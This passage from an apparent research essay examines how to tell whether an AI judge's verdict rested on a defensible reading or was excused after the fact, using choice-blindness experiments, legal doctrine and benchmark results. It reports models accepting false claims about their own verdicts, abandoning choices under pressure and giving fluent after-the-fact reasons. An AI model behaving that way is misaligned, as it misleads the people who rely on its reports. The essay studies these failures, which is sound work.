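A single changed verdict would be weak evidence. Suppose the judge marks 50 matched pairs of reports with eight-year-old trials. A judge who keeps the ten-year limit but makes a careless mistake on 10% of reports would give different verdicts on about nine pairs, and the clear report would do better in roughly half of those. If 14 pairs differed and the clear report did better in 12, carelessness would be a poor explanation, because a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

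The judge may also have a good reason to change the limit. While marking, it might learn that several large trials appeared three years ago and decide that ten years is too long for this clinic. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) similarly distinguishes healthy revision from capitulation when a model changes its stance. Researchers could have the judge apply the new limit to every report, including the pleasant ones it has already passed, to check that it has revised the standard and not just shortened the limit for the clumsy reports.

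The commitment must also be specific. A commitment to "whatever specialists regard as recent" would let the judge choose a limit after seeing each report. It would be better to have the judge mark a few short invented cases in advance, including some near the likely boundary.

### Innocent changes and consistent mistakes

Models can interpret the same words differently even when nobody's interest has changed. GPT-5 succeeded in two of four attempts at one of Cao's upgrade tasks, with the same policy and customer each time. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even well-formed rules can be interpreted inconsistently in different contexts. Researchers therefore need to repeat both the original and the reversed conditions to measure how often the reading changes on its own.

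They should also hold the amount of reasoning constant. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. People usually infer this, although "some" is still literally true if all of them do. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" literally more often. GPT-5 inferred "not all" about 21 percentage points less often at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro inferred it about 9 points more often. Neither answer benefited the models, so a literal reading alone is not a sign of exploitation. A judge that reasons longer about reports it dislikes might interpret them differently just because of the extra reasoning.

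The reversal can also change what the words mean. Swapping the payoffs in a game changes which cards the rule rewards, and a reader might reasonably take that as a clue to the rule's purpose. The clumsily written migraine reports avoid this problem, since a report's prose style doesn't affect how old a trial can be. A task may also contain an explicit rule for resolving doubts in one party's favour. If a tax law said that ambiguous conditions should benefit the taxpayer, choosing the cheaper grouping in both cases would be correct.

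Passing the test isn't enough to make a reading defensible. If a judge wrote down a limit of twenty years and applied it to every report, we could rule out that the judge had adjusted it to suit each one, but the limit would still have to fit the clinic's purpose.

An author's bad faith also doesn't show that the judge erred, because the output has to satisfy the task whatever the author's motive. Claude chose the second grouping because it scored 90 points, but that grouping is an ordinary way to read the rule, and a judge who accepts the 90 points may have read it that way for good reasons.

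A judge's verdicts on a pair of cases can be inconsistent even if each is defensible alone. Suppose the judge accepts Claude's 90 points under the original rule, then accepts 90 points for the same card after the payoffs are swapped. A reasonable reading supports each verdict, so neither is a judging error by itself, but no single reading supports both. A study that excuses both would have to credit the judge with two incompatible readings of the same words, unless a rule resolves doubts in the player's favour.

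## What an explanation given after the verdict is worth

Most studies have only one verdict per output and no reversed condition to compare it with, so researchers often ask the judge to explain the verdict. If the migraine judge answers, "I saw that the trials were ten years old and thought that was recent enough", the researchers have a defensible reading and a first-hand report that the verdict was based on it. The report is worth less the more easily a judge who never looked at the dates could have given the same answer.

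Suppose the researchers think it equally likely that the judge did or didn't weigh the dates, and that 95% of judges who weighed them could give a sensible account when challenged, but so could 80% of those who didn't. A sensible account then raises the probability that this judge weighed the dates from 50% to only about 54%, because $0.95/(0.95+0.80) \approx 0.54$. These percentages are invented, but psychologists have tested how readily people explain choices they didn't make.

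### Explaining the answer one rejected

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that one's choice has been replaced. In the best-known experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly switched the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

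Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the kind of preference judgements developers use to train AI models. Fifty people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each picked the better response in 20 pairs of short AI responses. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had just rejected. Because the other response wasn't on the page, participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had chosen.

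Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. Participants' justifications for the swaps they didn't object to were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time, so a researcher couldn't identify the false explanations by looking for short or hasty ones.

One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer which said that Venus shines as a bright star in the morning, that people associated it with the Devil, and that the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant wrote that the response "provides specific and accurate information" and cited the comparison with the moon and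 the sun, which appeared only in the rejected answer. That answer confuses Lucifer with Venus, so the information the participant called accurate was wrong.

A researcher who had only the justification would see nothing wrong with it, because preferring specific facts is a reasonable standard for choosing between answers. The participant may sincerely have believed they had applied that standard, so an after-the-fact excuse need not be dishonest.

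### Explanations that matched the first choice

Wu also had AI models sort the 200 justifications by which response their content came from.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the displayed response was not the one chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Comes from the response the participant chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Comes from the displayed response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too general to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

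One participant wrote that the response "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do". This was true of the response they had chosen but not of the one shown in its place. Wu regards such cases as a sign of implicit memory, because the participants did not report a swap but their explanations followed their original choice. It is also possible that they barely read the second page and wrote down what they remembered.

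In either case, the explanations contained information about the earlier choice. Of the 111 justifications that didn't mention a swap and were specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) matched the response the participant had actually chosen. The 91% figure is therefore not the share of explanations that people made up. Only 21% clearly drew on the wrong response, although general ones, such as "Good response. I like it", would have fitted almost any choice.

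The figure also overstates how often people failed to notice the swap. Participants who criticised the displayed response but didn't say they had chosen the other one counted as not detecting it. Nine participants who never objected later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Some of them may have noticed at the time but, as paid workers, found it easier to write something than to contradict the website.

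Fifty people is a small sample, and the 18 objections came from only 11 of them. Wu calculated the 95% interval for undetected swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, as if all 200 trials were independent, so it is probably too narrow. Some choices may also have been easy to forget. The rule for selecting pairs allowed responses that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time (guessing would give about 50%). Wu is the study's only author, and AI models did the initial coding, so a larger replication with independent human coders would be valuable.

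Even a perfect replication of this experiment would differ from the migraine judge's case. Wu's participants were explaining a choice they hadn't made, so an explanation based on the displayed response couldn't be the true reason for their choice. The migraine judge did pass the report, so the account of the dates may be accurate. The experiment doesn't show how often people misreport the reasons for their real choices. It does show that people can fluently give a reason that played no part in their choice, so fluency alone is poor evidence that the reason was real.

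### Fifteen models asked about their verdicts

When a language model explains an earlier verdict, its only memory of that verdict is the text in front of it. Wu tested how fifteen models from eight providers used that text. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and gave its choice with reasons. In the next message, the experimenter calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to explain, with its first answer still in view.

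Nine of the models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had rejected Response A for describing materials "in vague terms". After the experimenter told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred Response A, the model praised the same response because it "directly addresses the user's request for specific information".

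In a second condition, the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The other two were excluded because a coding error had mixed the false attribution with the pressure. Models that corrected the experimenter for calmly misstating their choice therefore usually abandoned that choice when the experimenter disagreed with it. They could still read what they had chosen, so lack of access to the record doesn't explain the change.

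Wu then repeated the calm misattribution after the models had given only a label, without reasoning, in their first answer. Four of the fifteen models accepted significantly more false attributions, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted fewer, and six still rejected nearly all of them. The abstract describes a rise "from near-zero to over 50%" without mentioning that it comes from a minority of the models. Still, the earlier reasoning evidently allowed some models to resist a false account of their own verdict.

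Wu also reports that models accepted misattributions more often when their first preference was weak. However, the study counted a preference as weak if it differed from the human label in the dataset, and a model can hold such a preference firmly. All fifteen models are also well behind current ones, which may behave differently.

These results suggest caution about how researchers question a judge. Asking "I suppose you took 'recent' to mean ten years?" attributes a reading to the judge and hints that it would be welcome. Wu misreported choices, not reasons, so the study doesn't show how many models would agree, but a yes would be weak evidence. Asking "What did you check, and what did you find?" at least doesn't supply the answer.

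### Checking explanations against known flaws

Researchers can test an explanation more directly if they already know what is wrong with the output. Recchia and colleagues asked models to decide whether expert-marked solutions from FindTheFlaws were correct, and to identify the flaw in those that weren't. Another model then compared each model's account of the flaw with the expert's.

A model can recognize that a solution is flawed without being able to identify the flaw. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. If a study had scored only the verdicts, the three would have looked like equally good judges.

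In another part of the collection, the model reviews someone else's argument about whether a program works. Some of these arguments reach the right verdict for a faulty reason, such as correctly calling a program broken but blaming the wrong part.

| What the reviewer has to find | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw in an answer to a medical question | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| The flaw in an argument that misjudges a program | 76.8% | 59.6% |
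| The flaw in an argument that reaches the right verdict for a faulty reason | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The last row resembles the task of a researcher who reads a judge's explanation and already thinks the verdict is acceptable. Both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with correct conclusions. A researcher who decides whether to excuse a disagreement by asking if the judge's explanation sounds reasonable will probably miss many bad explanations too.

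The percentages measure that ability only approximately. The experts often disagreed about what was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues usually compared a reviewer's answer with one expert's description, so a reviewer who found a different, real flaw could lose credit. The medical figure for experts comes from a single clinician. The confidence interval printed beside the 40.1% can't be right, since it runs from 74.1% to 86.7%. It matches the interval for the medical questions.

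The same method can help with a judge who passes a bad output. Suppose researchers mix 40 reports with a known fault in their dates into the migraine judge's work and ask for brief notes with each verdict. A judge who writes "both trials are ten years old, but little has changed since" has noticed the possible fault and decided to accept it. A judge whose notes cover only clarity and organisation may not have noticed it. If the judge mentions the dates in only four of the 40 reports' notes, a later claim to have weighed them in the disputed report is hard to believe without further evidence. If the judge mentions them in 36, the claim is plausible even when the disputed report has no notes.

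If the judge rejects one of the 40 reports for an unrelated reason, researchers should count the rejection as correct when measuring how often its verdicts match the reference, but not when measuring how often it finds the dates. Before concluding that the judge was lucky, they should check whether its stated reason is a second real fault that the experts missed.

### Late reasons in US courts

American courts regularly review decisions that an institution later defends with new arguments. The main rule for such cases comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in the company while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that made them surrender those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders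 received stock in the new company. The Commission accepted that the managers had bought the shares openly and at a fair price, but said that the courts' existing rules for people in positions of trust forbade the purchases.

The Court found that the existing rules did not forbid them. The Commission also argued before the Court that experience had taught it how much power managers have over the timing of a reorganisation. The Court agreed that the Commission could have acted on such concerns, but they "were not those upon which its action was based". The Court could not uphold the order on reasons the Commission had not relied on, so it sent the case back.

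Three justices disagreed. Justice Black wrote that the Commission's reasons were already clear and that the ruling would only make it "use more words". He was partly right. The Commission refused to approve an amended plan, a lower court overturned that refusal, and in 1947 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court. The rule had stopped the Commission from defending its first decision with new reasons, but the Commission could still make a new decision based on them.

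The 1943 opinion contrasts this with the rule for lower courts. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court will normally uphold the result, because it could have supplied the right reason itself. But it can't uphold a result that depends on a fact only a jury may decide if no jury has decided it. Similarly, it can't make a policy judgement that Congress left to an agency.

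Studies of AI judges need both rules, for different questions. A reasonable reading can justify a verdict even if a researcher thinks of it a year later, but it can't show that the judge will handle the next report well, because that depends on how the judge actually reached its verdict. Researchers who excuse a disagreement because of a late explanation should say whether they mean that the verdict was defensible or that the judge is reliable.

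### When a court defers to a reading

The Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) deals with ambiguity more directly. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first application. A regulation allowed this if the agency had overlooked "relevant" service records. The agency took "relevant" to mean records that bore on its reason for refusing him, his lack of a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. Kisor argued that a record could be relevant to some other part of his claim. An appeals court thought neither reading was unreasonable, called the regulation ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading.

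The Supreme Court held that the appeals court had been too quick to find the regulation ambiguous. A court must first study the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose, and may not "wave the ambiguity flag" just because the wording is hard to understand at first. This analysis will resolve many apparent ambiguities. If a real one remains, the agency's reading must be one that the analysis left open.

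Even then, the court must ask how the agency arrived at its reading. The reading has to be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its "fair and considered judgment". A position that the agency adopts to defend an earlier action does not qualify. A new reading that would surprise people who relied on an older one usually does not qualify either.

The opinion leaves room for late readings that are not excuses. In an earlier case, the Court had accepted a reading that an agency first gave in a legal brief. That agency wasn't a party to the case and was answering a question from the Court, so the Court had no reason to suspect it of defending itself. This suggests that researchers should ask the judges in their studies about their readings before revealing that an expert disagrees, and should also ask about verdicts the expert agrees with, so that being asked doesn't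 reveal a disagreement.

### Where the legal comparison fails

Four of the justices in *Kisor* justified deference to agencies by presuming that Congress wants agencies to settle the meaning of their own rules, since agencies write the rules, know the subject and answer to an elected president. This justification doesn't depend on agencies being especially honest about their reasons. The migraine judge didn't write the request and has no authority to decide what it means. The clinic is closer to the agency, so its own account of what it meant by "recent" usually deserves more weight than the judge's, unless that account is a new requirement invented to reject the report. Deference also has legal limits. As Alicea (2026) recounts in *A Look At Loper Bright's Uneven Effect On Immigration Law*, the Supreme Court ended a related kind of deference in 2024 and gave federal courts the final say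 over the statutes that agencies administer.

Chenery is also partly a rule about who may decide. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in *The Yale Law Journal*, notes that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds that Congress never stated, and argues that the stricter rule for agencies rests on more than distrust of their lawyers. An agency can satisfy the rule even if its officials chose the outcome first and found reasons for it later, as long as its written opinion states those reasons when it acts. Researchers studying a judge want to know what produced the verdict, and for that purpose an official statement of reasons may be no more reliable than one given later.

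Courts can also send a case back for a fresh decision. Researchers can ask the judge to mark the migraine report again, but by then the dispute over the dates can affect its answer. The second verdict may be better, and people who need a usable report should want it, but researchers still have to score the first one. Finally, agencies normally publish reasons, while many AI judges return only a label. Applying Chenery strictly would mean rejecting every verdict given without reasons, even the correct ones. It makes more sense to record the basis of such a verdict as unknown.

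### Records made before anyone objects

A record's date matters less than whether the judge made it before or while reaching the verdict, and whether it mentions the feature that later came into dispute. A prompt record can still be unreliable. Wu's participants reached the justification page less than a second after choosing, yet 42 of their explanations drew on the response they had rejected.

Working notes can show that a judge checked the dates in a report, which a definition of "recent" written before opening the report can't. A note such as "Both trials from 2016, slow-moving field, acceptable" records the dates, the judge's interpretation and the decision. "Dates checked" records much less, since a judge could write it on every report out of habit.

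Suppose that 60% of judges who weigh the dates mention them in their notes, and that 5% of those who don't weigh them still write something that looks like a mention. If the researchers again start from 50%, such a note raises the probability that the judge weighed the dates to about 92% ($0.60/0.65$). Finding no note lowers it to about 30% ($0.40/1.35$). These invented numbers illustrate why a specific note written in time is far stronger evidence than the later account in the earlier example, and why a missing note is only moderate evidence that the judge didn't weigh the dates.

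Logs of a reviewer's actions are harder to produce by habit. A record of their searches, the pages they opened and the tests they ran on a program can show whether they ever encountered the fault. If none of their saved tests used an empty file, they can't later claim to have seen the program crash on one and judged it unimportant, unless they found the crash by reading the code. Logs don't show how the reviewer interpreted what they saw, so they work best alongside notes.

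For a model judge, the equivalent is the full reasoning it wrote before the verdict, along with the exact instructions and output it received. Researchers should save all of this, because a model asked later can only construct an account from the text they give it. To check whether the reasoning reflects what determined the verdict, they can change only the trial dates and run the judge again several times. If the reasoning cites the dates but the judge reaches the same verdict when the trials are 40 years old, the dates probably had little effect on the verdict.

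Requiring reasons has drawbacks. A judge who must write a note about dates will look at them more often, so the study may overestimate how well the judge performs without notes. Having to give reasons can also distort the verdict. In the first version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues describe a debater that recognises the right answer from patterns it can't put into words, and may do better by choosing an answer that is easier to defend. Similarly, a headache specialist who senses that a report is unsound but can't yet say why might pass it because that verdict is easier to defend. Letting judges write "unsure why" would reduce that pressure.

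When no early record exists, researchers can still get a better late account by hiding the output before asking the judge to explain the verdict. The Columbus justification was informative because it described a response that was no longer on the page. If the migraine judge remembers that the trials were about ten years old, without seeing the report again and before hearing of any objection, the judge must have noticed their age, but a judge who can't remember may have noticed it and forgotten. Retractions like those in the VariErr study are also more informative if the judge makes them before hearing any objection.
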